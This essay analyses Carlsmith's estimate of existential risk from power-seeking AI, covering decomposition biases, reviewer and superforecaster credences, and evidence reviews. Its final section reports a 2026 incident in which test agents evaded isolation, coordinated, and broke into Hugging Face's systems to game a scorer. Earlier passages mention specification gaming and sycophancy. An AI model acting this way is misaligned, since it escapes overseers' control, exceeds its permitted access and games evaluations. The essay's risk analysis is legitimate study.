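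Lifland accepted that risks unrelated to AI were outside the report's scope, but answered that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent them. If one company builds a safe system but nobody can stop the next company from building a dangerous one, the first company may only have postponed the catastrophe. This is a good reason to think harder about what avoiding disempowerment would require, but it doesn't require choosing a broader outcome to estimate.

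A broad outcome also makes it difficult to say what AI has caused. The question about 60% of humanity dying covered any such catastrophe that would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, thought that a nuclear war would probably count if AI had led to it by shifting the balance of power. This test includes structural risk, but it also includes almost everything else. Blake expected AI to be so widespread by 2100 that it was hard to imagine any disaster on that scale, short of an asteroid strike, without a major AI component. Carlsmith's requirement that the harm come from AI systems' faulty objectives is much stricter, and it identifies a problem engineers could try to fix.

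These are good arguments for estimating a narrow outcome, provided that nobody presents the result as the total risk from AI. They give weaker support to Carlsmith's exact boundary. An author could instead estimate how likely it is that nearly everyone permanently loses power, either to AI systems or to the few people who control them. This outcome would include gradual disempowerment and most AI-assisted coups, and reviewers would still not need a view on pandemics. Nuclear war and social collapse would need their own estimates, which is reasonable because the remedies are so different. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI development, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor different parts of society and share what they find.

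She also warns that people who study these risks separately may miss how one adds to another. As with coup attempts, this affects even an estimate limited to misaligned AI, because a society weakened by disinformation and unemployment would be less able to regain control from AI systems. Suppose there is a 25% chance that society will be weakened in this way, and that premise 5 has a probability of 70% if it is and 30% if it isn't. The weighted average is 40%, the probability Carlsmith gives. If we then learned that society had been weakened, the product of his six credences would rise from 5.1% to 9.0%, even if we had learned nothing new about the AI systems.

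## How splitting the question changes people's estimates

Two people can agree on which catastrophe to estimate and still get different numbers because they divided the question into different parts. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s. Their experiments mostly concern everyday topics such as cars and wheat, so applying the results to a chain of premises about AI takes some care.

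### Causes missing from the list

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people use a fault tree, a diagram that organises the things that could go wrong with a system, in this case the reasons a car won't start. In one test, experienced mechanics saw a tree with seven main branches: a weak battery, faults in the starting, ignition and fuel systems, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Other mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

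When a cause of car failure is left off the diagram, its cases should be counted under "all other problems". Suppose mechanics who see the full tree put 40 cases under the three branches that the shorter tree omits, and 5 under "all other problems". Equally knowledgeable mechanics who see the shorter tree should put about 45 under "all other problems". If they don't notice that anything is missing, they will instead spread the 40 cases across the branches they can see and leave about 5 under "all other problems". *Fault Trees* reports that people erred in this direction and were "quite insensitive" to what the experimenters had left out.

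Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons. People might fail to think of causes that the tree leaves out. They might be unsure where a cause belongs and file it under one of the remaining branches. Or they might trust that whoever drew the tree had included everything important. Russo and Kolzow found that failing to think of missing causes was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that uncertainty about where causes belong added to the problem.

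For Carlsmith's premises, the residual corresponds to "all other problems", and an absorbed scenario corresponds to a cause that could go under more than one branch. The mechanics were given a line for everything else, but readers of the six premises have to add one themselves, so any residual they state is likely to be too small.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about a subject adjusted better for missing causes, though still not completely. Mechanics have seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start, but nobody has comparable experience with AI catastrophes.

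### Splitting one possibility into several

Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that people judged a cause to be more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Adding detail to the tree without splitting a branch had only small effects.

The psychologists Tversky and Koehler developed a general theory of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994), arguing that people can give the same event different probabilities when it is described differently. Their experiments confirmed that people judge a possibility more likely when it is "unpacked" into parts. For example, someone might give AI catastrophe a 5% chance, then give 3% each to an AI takeover, an AI-assisted coup and gradual disempowerment. If no two of those can happen together, they add up to 9%, although the 5% was supposed to include all of them. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect, so a list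 of ways to avoid a catastrophe makes the catastrophe seem less likely.

This doesn't apply directly to a premise chain, because a fault tree lists alternatives, any one of which can stop the car, whereas Carlsmith's scenario requires all of his premises to be true. But each premise also suggests a way for the scenario not to happen. Perhaps nobody can build APS systems, the incentives are weak, or safe systems are easy to build. Anyone who works through the list considers six ways to avoid disaster and only one way for it to happen. If support theory holds here, the list should make disaster seem less likely than a direct question would. By the same reasoning, a list of six different AI catastrophes should make a catastrophe seem more likely.

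Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found a related bias that they call partition dependence. When an analyst divides the possibilities into a set of events, people's estimates lean towards giving every event the same probability. Fox and Clemen suspect that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know.

*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, which describes a replication of an earlier experiment on this bias, includes an example about the weather. If people consider whether or not Sunday will be the hottest day of the week, they have two possibilities, and dividing the probability equally would give Sunday a 1/2 chance. If they consider which of the seven days will be hottest, dividing it equally would give Sunday a 1/7 chance, even though they have learned nothing new about the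 weather.

Carlsmith's premises are six yes-or-no questions. A person with no relevant knowledge could split the probability equally between yes and no, giving each premise 50%, and multiplying the six would give a risk estimate of 1.6%. With only three premises, the same method would give 12.5%, which is eight times higher.

### When splitting improves an estimate

Breaking a hard question into easier ones is standard advice, and sometimes it works very well. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested when it does. They recruited 280 people through advertisements in a university newspaper and collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. Some participants estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated several components, which the researchers multiplied together.

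The table gives the typical error for six of the ten quantities as a ratio. An error of 2 means the estimate was twice or half the correct answer, and a perfect estimate has an error of 1.

| Quantity | Error when estimated directly | Error when split |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
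| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Splitting the question improved estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but worsened them for three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting improves accuracy only when the answer is both extreme and very uncertain.

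The reported improvement of roughly 20-fold for the large quantities is overstated. The figure behind it, 19.78, is the median difference between the two error ratios, which doesn't measure how many times smaller the errors became. Dividing one ratio by the other gives a factor of 50 for car accidents, only 1.3 for athletic shoes, and 1.7 and 6.6 for the two middle quantities.

Large numbers are hard to estimate directly because few people have any feel for the difference between 40 million and 4 billion. Splitting the question lets them work with more familiar numbers, but it helps only if they can estimate the parts better than the whole. It also matters that the errors in the parts aren't all in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. For the Argentine immigrants, the parts were no easier to estimate than the total, and the errors weren't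 independent. Splitting made the typical error almost ten times worse.

One reason to doubt that the gains from splitting would carry over to a chain of probabilities is that people can easily grasp a number like 5%, even when the estimate is very uncertain. Splitting might help someone who thinks the risk is closer to one in ten million more, because very small numbers are as confusing as very large ones.

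The parts of the chain may also be harder to judge than the whole. Judging premise 5 means estimating whether humanity would regain control in a world where AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage, which is harder than estimating how many cars are on the road.

A person's errors in estimating the premises are probably in the same direction, because their general attitude to AI affects every estimate. If an optimist's six credences are each a tenth too low, such as 45% instead of 50%, their product is about 47% too low.

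A well-chosen calculation of a quantity also covers all of it. For example, multiplying the number of households by the average number of magazines per household gives the total number of magazines in those households. But multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises leaves out the residual, which is the probability of a catastrophe that happens without all the premises being true.

There is little direct evidence on how splitting a question affects probability estimates. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, relies on a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues. They found only a few cases in which researchers had compared split forecasts with those of a control group that forecast the whole. The successes they describe involved time series, where forecasters did better by estimating the trend, the seasonal pattern and the effects of special events separately.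 They also warned that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra judgements tire people out.

The post suggests a quick test in which four experienced forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, randomly assigned to split it or not. Together they could make 70 forecasts in under six hours. The questions would need answers that people could soon check, so the test wouldn't show how well anyone can judge the state of the world after an AI disaster. But it would help show whether multiplying probabilities generally makes forecasts too low.

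### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March, Trump had got through four of them. Silver's figures gave him a 25% chance of getting through the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

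Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, uses this case to explain Yudkowsky's objection that listing enough stages can make almost anything look improbable, even things that later happen. The objection groups together three errors that have different remedies.

One error is to give later stages the probabilities they seem to have today, instead of the ones they would have if the earlier stages had gone well. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of being an exceptional campaigner, who would pass each of six stages with 90% probability. Any other candidate would pass each stage with 40% probability. Before the campaign starts, the chance of passing any given stage is therefore 45%, and multiplying that figure across six stages gives 0.8%. The correct answer is 5.7%, almost seven times higher, because a candidate who survives the early stages is probably exceptional.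 After four successes, the chance of two more is 64%.

Silver knew he needed conditional probabilities, but Yudkowsky argues that people who only imagine four surprising successes change their minds much less than people who see them happen.

Another error is to treat a stage as necessary when it isn't. The last stage in Silver's estimate was a fight at the party's convention, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one. In a premise chain, the same error is to ignore the residual, which is the chance that the outcome happens even if a premise is false. The remedy is to estimate that chance.

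The remaining error is to avoid very high and very low probabilities. If every stage in a list of six really has a 90% chance, the product is 53%. Someone who finds 90% overconfident and writes 80% each time gets 26%. The estimate falls proportionally further below the correct figure as the list gets longer, so a sceptic who wants a low answer has a reason to add stages.

Silver's forecast is weak evidence that the method fails in general. Arbital allows that he might have been right to think Trump's chances were low at the start, since many people were surprised. People are also more likely to remember this forecast because Trump won, and they rarely write about candidates who lost after a similar list put their chances at 2%.

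Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work for him. Yudkowsky criticised the estimate as an egregious case of the multiple stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and saw only one realistic route to revival. He accepted that the method can mislead. His first version included so many categories of "other" that it gave a 75% chance of failure for "other reasons".

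Kaufman noted that businesses often use such chains and that they work fairly well. A company might estimate how many people will see an advertisement, how many of those will visit its website and how many of those will buy something. Kaufman thinks these estimates are much better than guessing the final figure directly. But the company can count visitors and buyers every week and correct its numbers, which nobody can do for premises about AI up to 2070.

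### How much of Carlsmith's 5% the fallacy could explain

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the objection to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He noted that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain would end up near 1.5% with six premises and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between those figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

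Soares gave the three premises in the shorter argument 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He suspected that the longer version would give him a lower figure, and when he tried it he got 69%. Part of that drop could be legitimate, because the six premises describe a more specific scenario than the three. He took the drop as a sign that he, too, had set his later probabilities too low.

The reluctance to give extreme probabilities explains little of the gap between 5% and 77%. It pulls high credences down towards 50%, but it also pulls low ones up, and Carlsmith's credences in premises 3 and 5 are only 40%. If this bias had moved all six of his credences a tenth of the way towards 50%, correcting for it would raise his 65% to 67% and his 95% to 100%, but lower his 40% to 39%. The product would rise only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

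Failing to account for the earlier premises could matter much more, because it could make the two 40% figures far too low. Soares argued that few AI systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone, since capabilities could pass through that range very quickly. If so, premise 5 should be very likely once premise 4 is true. Carlsmith replied that he had some sympathy with this argument and had been considering revising his probability for premise 5 because of it. Raising it from 40% to 80% would double his total.

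Learning that an earlier premise is true can also make a later one less likely. Carlsmith imagined an AI system that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control. He expected a worldwide backlash, with research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres, which would lower the chance of permanent disempowerment. Soares agreed that such a disaster might have that effect but thought it very unlikely to happen, because the AI's capabilities would have to fall within a narrow range. They disagreed more about how an AI disaster would unfold than about how to multiply probabilities.

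Carlsmith was also unsure what common cause could link all the premises, as an exceptional candidate links the stages of a campaign. He suggested a very fast increase in AI capabilities or general incompetence in how governments respond to danger. But he saw no obvious reason why APS systems would be harder to make safe just because they arrived sooner. The link might instead be in the evidence. For example, if Yudkowsky turned out to be right about when advanced AI would arrive, that would be some reason to trust his other predictions, even if the events were unrelated.

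### Listing what has to go right

Lifland thought that asking how catastrophe happens lowers people's estimates partly because it's easy to overlook how many developers have to behave well. Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to imagine one AI system, or a few, and ask how likely those systems are to disempower humanity.

Suppose that 20 companies could each build such a system, and each has a 95% chance of never deploying a dangerous one. A reader who considers only one company sees a 5% risk. If the companies' outcomes are independent, the chance that all 20 avoid a dangerous deployment is only 36%. If they all rely on the same safety method, they may succeed or fail together, and that chance could be as high as 95%. Lifland's argument therefore depends partly on how similar the companies' systems are.

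He connected this with people's reluctance to give extreme probabilities. If safety requires every developer to behave well for decades, a credence of 95% or more in some premises may be justified but will feel overconfident. He thought forecasters should at least make both kinds of estimate and reconcile them. Carlsmith agreed that the report could emphasize more the need to reach a situation where nobody deploys these systems.

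Soares gave an example of such an estimate, using numbers he didn't endorse. He wrote that humanity might need three things to survive until 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that takes the problem seriously and is competent to deal with it. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

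Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive even if not all three were true. Advanced AI could arrive within 20 years and still be safe, or the problem could be easy enough for a less competent community to solve. Critics raise the same objection to his own premises.

Someone could accept both sets of numbers. If meeting Soares's three conditions guaranteed survival, the chance of survival would be at least 22.5%. Carlsmith's premises imply at least a 5.1% chance of catastrophe, which leaves 72.4% for futures in which neither set of conditions is fully met. A reader who sees only Carlsmith's list may count nearly all of those futures as safe, while one who sees only Soares's may count them all as catastrophic.

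### Carlsmith's defence and his own checks

In his report, Carlsmith anticipated the objection about multiple stages. His warning that a short list can hide how many things have to happen applies to direct forecasts too. He added that finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and that some events do need many things to happen.

In his replies to Soares, he gave the example of a prediction that you will win the lottery just before New Year's Day and then, on the day itself, get hit by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone judging this should estimate the probability of each part and multiply. He added that if you did win, you should start to suspect that whoever made the prediction could somehow foresee the future, which would make the rest more likely too. He thinks it takes judgement to divide an argument into the independent things it requires, without adding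 more. If one factor connects several premises, a good list should include it as a premise.

This is a sound reply to anyone who rejects all premise chains, but it doesn't show that six is the right number of premises here. Carlsmith thought three premises, as in the shorter version in his appendix, were close to the minimum, because the argument depends on AI arriving, safety being a hard problem, and people failing to solve it.

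If his credences had merely reflected a habit of giving middling answers, the shorter version should have produced a much higher number than the longer one, but both gave about 5%. He was trying to keep the two consistent, though, so their agreement isn't good evidence in his favour. He found the reformulations somewhat helpful but admits that they probably don't do much to prevent bias.

The positive versions, which give about a 95% chance of avoiding the scenario, test even less. Soares pointed out that they turn a list of things that must all happen into a list of alternatives, any of which would avoid the scenario. With either version, answering about 50% to all six questions gives about a 2% chance of the scenario and a 98% chance of avoiding it. Carlsmith replied that he had meant the positive versions to address a different problem, which is that people may give any claim they read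 a low probability because they think it virtuous to be sceptical. Support theory suggests that this problem may be small for single premises. Tversky and Koehler found that people's probabilities for a claim and its opposite add up to 100%, so reversing each question shouldn't change the answers much.

Carlsmith also wrote all the versions of his argument himself. If he overlooked a common cause or a route to catastrophe when he wrote the six premises, he would probably overlook it again when he shortened them. A better check would be to randomly assign reviewers to see six premises, three premises, or only the conclusion. Carlsmith also considered splitting the argument into many more premises to find hidden requirements. He thought this might well be valuable but didn't attempt it.

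### What the superforecasters answered

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probability of each premise. They first worked alone. Later they could question one another's views on a shared platform, and they could update their forecasts a final time in May 2023. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer at the time, paid for the project. The table compares the group's final median answers with Carlsmith's 2021 credences.

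| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six answers | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did, 42% compared with his 21%. But they were much more confident that people would prevent a major disaster or recover from one. Their estimate for premise 5 was only 5%, so a habit of giving middling answers can't explain why the product of all their estimates is so low.

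They also doubted that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers that question largely ethical, and he was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Multiplying his 95% for premise 6 by their medians for the other premises gives 0.5%.

When the superforecasters estimated the chance that all six premises were true, their median answer was 1%, about five times the product of their medians. This looks like evidence that splitting the question lowered their estimates, but the same gap can appear when every forecaster multiplies correctly. In this invented example, three people judge two premises:

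| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise, given the first | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Ben | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Carla | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

The median estimates for the two premises multiply to 1%, but the median estimate that both are true is 9%. Anna doubts only the first premise, and Ben doubts only the second. Taking the median of each column combines their doubts, so the result resembles the estimate of someone who doubts both premises, like Carla. With other numbers, the product of the medians can be higher than the median of the products.

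The superforecasters may have differed in the same way, with some expecting people to prevent a disaster and others expecting people to recover from one. Or they may have found the six-premise figure too low and given a higher number when they considered the whole scenario. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to compare each forecaster's overall answer with the product of that forecaster's six answers. The survey did ask forecasters whether, and in which direction, their product differed from the estimate they would have given directly.

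The superforecasters also answered a separate set of questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI with general abilities comparable to a person's. Their median estimates were a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. The 6% is six times their answer for Carlsmith's premises, but it assumes that AGI arrives and covers the period up to 2200 instead of 2070. Multiplying the two medians, which requires the same caution as before, gives about a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and then causes such a catastrophe by 2200.

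That is still more than 1%, but the additional 130 years could easily account for the difference. The question about AGI also didn't require the catastrophe to satisfy Carlsmith's six premises. The forecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070, twice their figure for AGI, and Carlsmith wasn't sure that the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap. To find out whether the premises themselves lowered the estimate, Good Judgment would have had to ask other superforecasters, who hadn't seen the premises, about the same catastrophe by the same date.

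## Whether evidence can count against the choice of premises

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report disagreed sharply with him, but they answered the same six questions. New evidence about AI could change anyone's answers, but it is harder to say what evidence could show that these were the wrong questions.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos described a similar problem in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). In his account, a research programme has a hard core of claims that its adherents don't give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they revise when observations conflict with the programme's predictions. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet,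 Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Einstein eventually explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

Lakatos thought it could be rational to protect a hard core. He asked whether the revisions made to protect it led to new predictions that came true, as with Neptune, or only explained away failures.

If Carlsmith's approach has a hard core, it is the decision to estimate the risk with these six premises. The premises themselves are not part of it, since anyone can give any of them a low probability, and he gave two of them only 40%.

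### Different numbers for the same premises

Carlsmith tested his result with low and high guesses and got totals from about 1% to 40%. In a 2021 forum reply, he had put the low end at 0.1%. If all six premises are equally likely, each needs a credence of about 86% for a total of 40%, 46% for 1%, and 32% for 0.1%. He also tried drawing the credences at random from ranges, which narrowed the results a little but missed some of the ways the premises could be correlated.

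Every version of this test multiplies answers to the same six questions, so it shows how much the risk estimate changes if the credences are wrong, but not the effect of choosing the wrong questions.

Twelve reviewers of the report gave totals that varied much more:

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for 4 to 6 together | – | – | Over 77% |
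| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
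| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | Unclear | 50% | – | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest total is more than three million times the lowest. Every premise received a credence of 20% or less from at least one reviewer, although the second anonymous reviewer, who put premise 6 far below 0.1%, may have misread it. Aschenbrenner put premise 6 at 50%, partly because he thought AI systems that escaped correction might turn out to have better values than humans.

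The shared list makes it easy to find the source of some disagreements. Thorstad's total is tiny mainly because of premises 3 and 5. Replacing those two credences with Carlsmith's raises it 32,000-fold, to 0.7%. The list also makes it possible to see disagreements between people whose totals match. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both reached 2%, but Wallace thought APS systems probably wouldn't exist by 2070 and would very likely do great damage if the first three premises were true. The anonymous reviewer expected APS systems to exist and thought great damage unlikely.

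### Where the list did not fit

Nine of the twelve gave a credence for every premise. The credences missing from the other three, and some comments from the nine, show where people had trouble expressing their views in Carlsmith's terms.

Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%, but his total was 65%. He worried about the multiple stage fallacy, so he may have thought multiplying the credences made the risk look too low. He may also have added the risk of catastrophes that the premises don't cover. The 21-point gap is larger than most of the other reviewers' entire estimates.

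Soares used the three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix, which has no separate premise about incentives. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he also wrote that the AI systems he considered worth worrying about didn't quite match the definition of an APS system, and that he would use his own definition. His systems can carry out long and deep chains of thought, enough to design something like a dangerous nanotechnology. He regarded strategic awareness as fairly unimportant and thought that much simpler behaviour than Carlsmith had in mind would count as planning. He acknowledged that some of their apparent disagreement might come from this change of definition. His 95% for the difficulty of alignment and Carlsmith's 40% are therefore estimates for slightly different claims.

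Carlsmith replied that the argument that AI systems will seek power requires strategic awareness, and that "the concept is crafted to play the necessary role" in it. That is a sensible way to build an argument, but it means that someone who expects danger for a different reason has no particular use for the concept.

Wallace objected to the division between premises 1 and 3. He suspected that people would need to understand an AI system's goals to build an APS system at all, in which case the research that makes premise 1 true would also tend to make premise 3 false. He could express this by giving premise 3 a low credence, and he gave it 30%. Other objections could not be expressed as a credence in any premise. Levinstein wanted more attention to the possibility that people would give AI systems power voluntarily, but he could not use any of the six premises to state how likely such a catastrophe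 was. Thorstad and Lifland both wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness, yet both gave a credence for premise 1, which depends on that concept.

The reviewers criticised the list of premises, and some departed from it. But a reader who compares only the totals will see a disagreement about how likely the scenario is, even where a reviewer objected to the scenario itself.

### How doubts about the framework affect the estimate

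In 2021 Bensinger asked Carlsmith what evidence would raise his estimate. Carlsmith mainly cited evidence against his reasons for optimism, such as signs that specialised systems couldn't do most valuable work or that people wouldn't respond to early accidents. He said he would also raise it if a group of experts as well established as climate scientists agreed on a higher figure, or if people with a long record of correctly predicting such catastrophes did. All of this evidence would change his estimate but not his choice of premises.

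Carlsmith has doubts about the framework. He told Soares that it might be a mistake to think of AI systems as roughly rational agents, and that similar assumptions had probably crept into his report. But he gave the possibility of a basic confusion as one of his reasons for optimism. If the concepts are wrong, some of the premises are probably false, so the doubt lowers his credences in them and his overall risk estimate.

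That adjustment is right for the catastrophe Carlsmith is estimating, because AI systems that don't behave like agents are less likely to take over by pursuing power. But they might still be dangerous in other ways. Similarly, a doctor who begins to doubt that a patient's chest pain comes from the heart should lower the probability of heart disease, but shouldn't conclude that the patient is healthy.

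The same thing can happen with evidence about the world. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's 5.1% and adds a residual of 3 points for other AI catastrophes, for a total of 8.1%. A general then uses AI systems to seize a country, and the systems obey him throughout. Their obedience might reasonably lower the person's credence in premise 3 from 40% to 30%, which reduces the product of the premises to 3.9%. The coup might also raise the residual to 6 points, for a total of 9.9%. Anyone who followed only the product would see the risk fall, even though the person's total estimate had risen.

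### The case for fixing the premises in advance

A defender could say that this isn't a fault, because choosing premises means choosing which question to ask, and a question can't be false. If someone asks how likely it is to rain in Paris on Saturday, snow in Oslo doesn't show that they asked the wrong question. Carlsmith explicitly asked about one kind of catastrophe, so evidence about coups belongs in an answer to a different question.

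Fixing the question in advance also prevents people from reinterpreting a failed prediction as a success. Medical researchers choose the main outcome of a drug trial before it begins, so that they can't search the results for something that happened to improve. Someone who gave a vague warning in 2021 that "AI will take over" could later cite a market crash, a rigged election or a generation that prefers chatbots to friends, but premise 4 would require AI systems to cause a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power in unintended ways. Lakatos would count this precision in the prediction's favour, because an author who can adjust the list of premises after every surprise never has to admit a mistake.

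This is a strong defence of the 5% as an answer to Carlsmith's question. It fails if someone reads the 5% as the total risk from AI, because they are then assuming that the residual is close to zero, and evidence can count against that assumption. A trial that measured only heart attacks can't show that a drug is safe, because the drug might cause strokes, however faithfully the researchers followed their plan. That is why trials also record other harms, which researchers can do without changing the outcome they chose at the start.

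Evidence could test one claim Carlsmith makes about his premises. He doesn't claim that his figure is the total risk, but he told Soares that scenarios outside his premises don't account for anything close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. He would have reason to doubt this if the worst incidents of power-seeking kept coming from systems that lacked strategic awareness, or that nobody had found attractive to deploy. The test works only if people can agree on which incidents fit the premises.

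### Hadshar's attempt to sort the evidence

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, assembled evidence for the kind of scenario Carlsmith describes. She reviewed the literature, built a database of examples and interviewed six AI researchers, none of them sceptical of existential risk. She organised the evidence under her own claims and showed in an appendix how those claims correspond to Carlsmith's premises.

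| Carlsmith's premise | Hadshar's closest claim | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | Capable, goal-directed systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use | Knowledge of their own situation replaces an understanding of power |
| 2. Strong incentives | None | She has no claim about incentives |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | Some capable systems will develop misaligned goals | She doesn't compare how hard safe and unsafe systems are to build |
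| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | Some capable, misaligned systems will seek power | She sets no threshold for damage |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | This power-seeking will permanently disempower humanity | Almost none |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | Permanent disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe | Almost none |

Hadshar says that her claims are closely related but not identical to Carlsmith's. She doesn't explain each change, but the available evidence suggests a reason for some of them. OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The system learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. This is a clear example of a system achieving a goal its designers specified but didn't really want. It provides very little evidence about whether safe APS systems would be much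 harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use. No single experiment could settle that, because the answer depends on future research and on what future buyers will accept.

The change to premise 1 matters more. A system could recognise that it was taking a test without understanding what it could do with power over people, or the reverse, so evidence for Hadshar's claim isn't automatically evidence for Carlsmith's.

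Even with Hadshar's adapted claims, some evidence was hard to classify. When language models state falsehoods, they may be achieving the wrong goal, or they may lack the information to answer correctly. When they flatter users by agreeing with them, they could be building influence, although Hadshar thinks they are probably imitating their training data. An image classifier learned to treat skin lesions as cancerous if there was a ruler in the photograph. One could say it had learned the wrong goal, or just that it was bad at recognising cancer.

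Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, and strong theoretical arguments that capable systems with goals would seek power. But she knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power in the real world because its goals were misaligned. She suggested that current systems might not yet be capable or goal-directed enough to do so.

Lakatos would call this explanation part of a protective belt, since it accounts for why a prediction hasn't come true yet. It doesn't have to be an excuse, because it leads to a further prediction, as the proposal of an unseen planet does. Examples should appear as systems become more capable and pursue goals for longer. Hadshar left open the possibility that the evidence was weak because the theory was wrong.

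### The July 2026 incident

By 2026, AI systems were working on long tasks with much less supervision. That July, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of a large number of AI agents, and some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, described these agents as having escaped OpenAI's control.

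The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

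*The Hugging Face Incident*, an account from July, had said that the AI was looking for the answer key. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automated scorer worked. Either motive sounds far more modest than wanting to control the world.

Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking can be compared with the incident one part at a time:

| Part of the definition | What the agents did | Does it fit? |
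|---|---|---|
| Active efforts | Hundreds of agents worked together for days | Yes |
| To gain or keep power | They broke into a company's systems, mainly to learn about the scorer | Only if temporary access counts as power |
| In unintended ways | They joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their tasks | Yes |
| Because of problems with their objectives | They pursued a passing score by means the testers didn't want | Probably, although the faulty test contributed |

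Someone could argue that the agents' motive rules out power-seeking, because they were trying to pass a test and what they were looking for would have been useless for almost anything else. On this view, they were doing what the boat-racing system did, but with much greater skill and much worse consequences.

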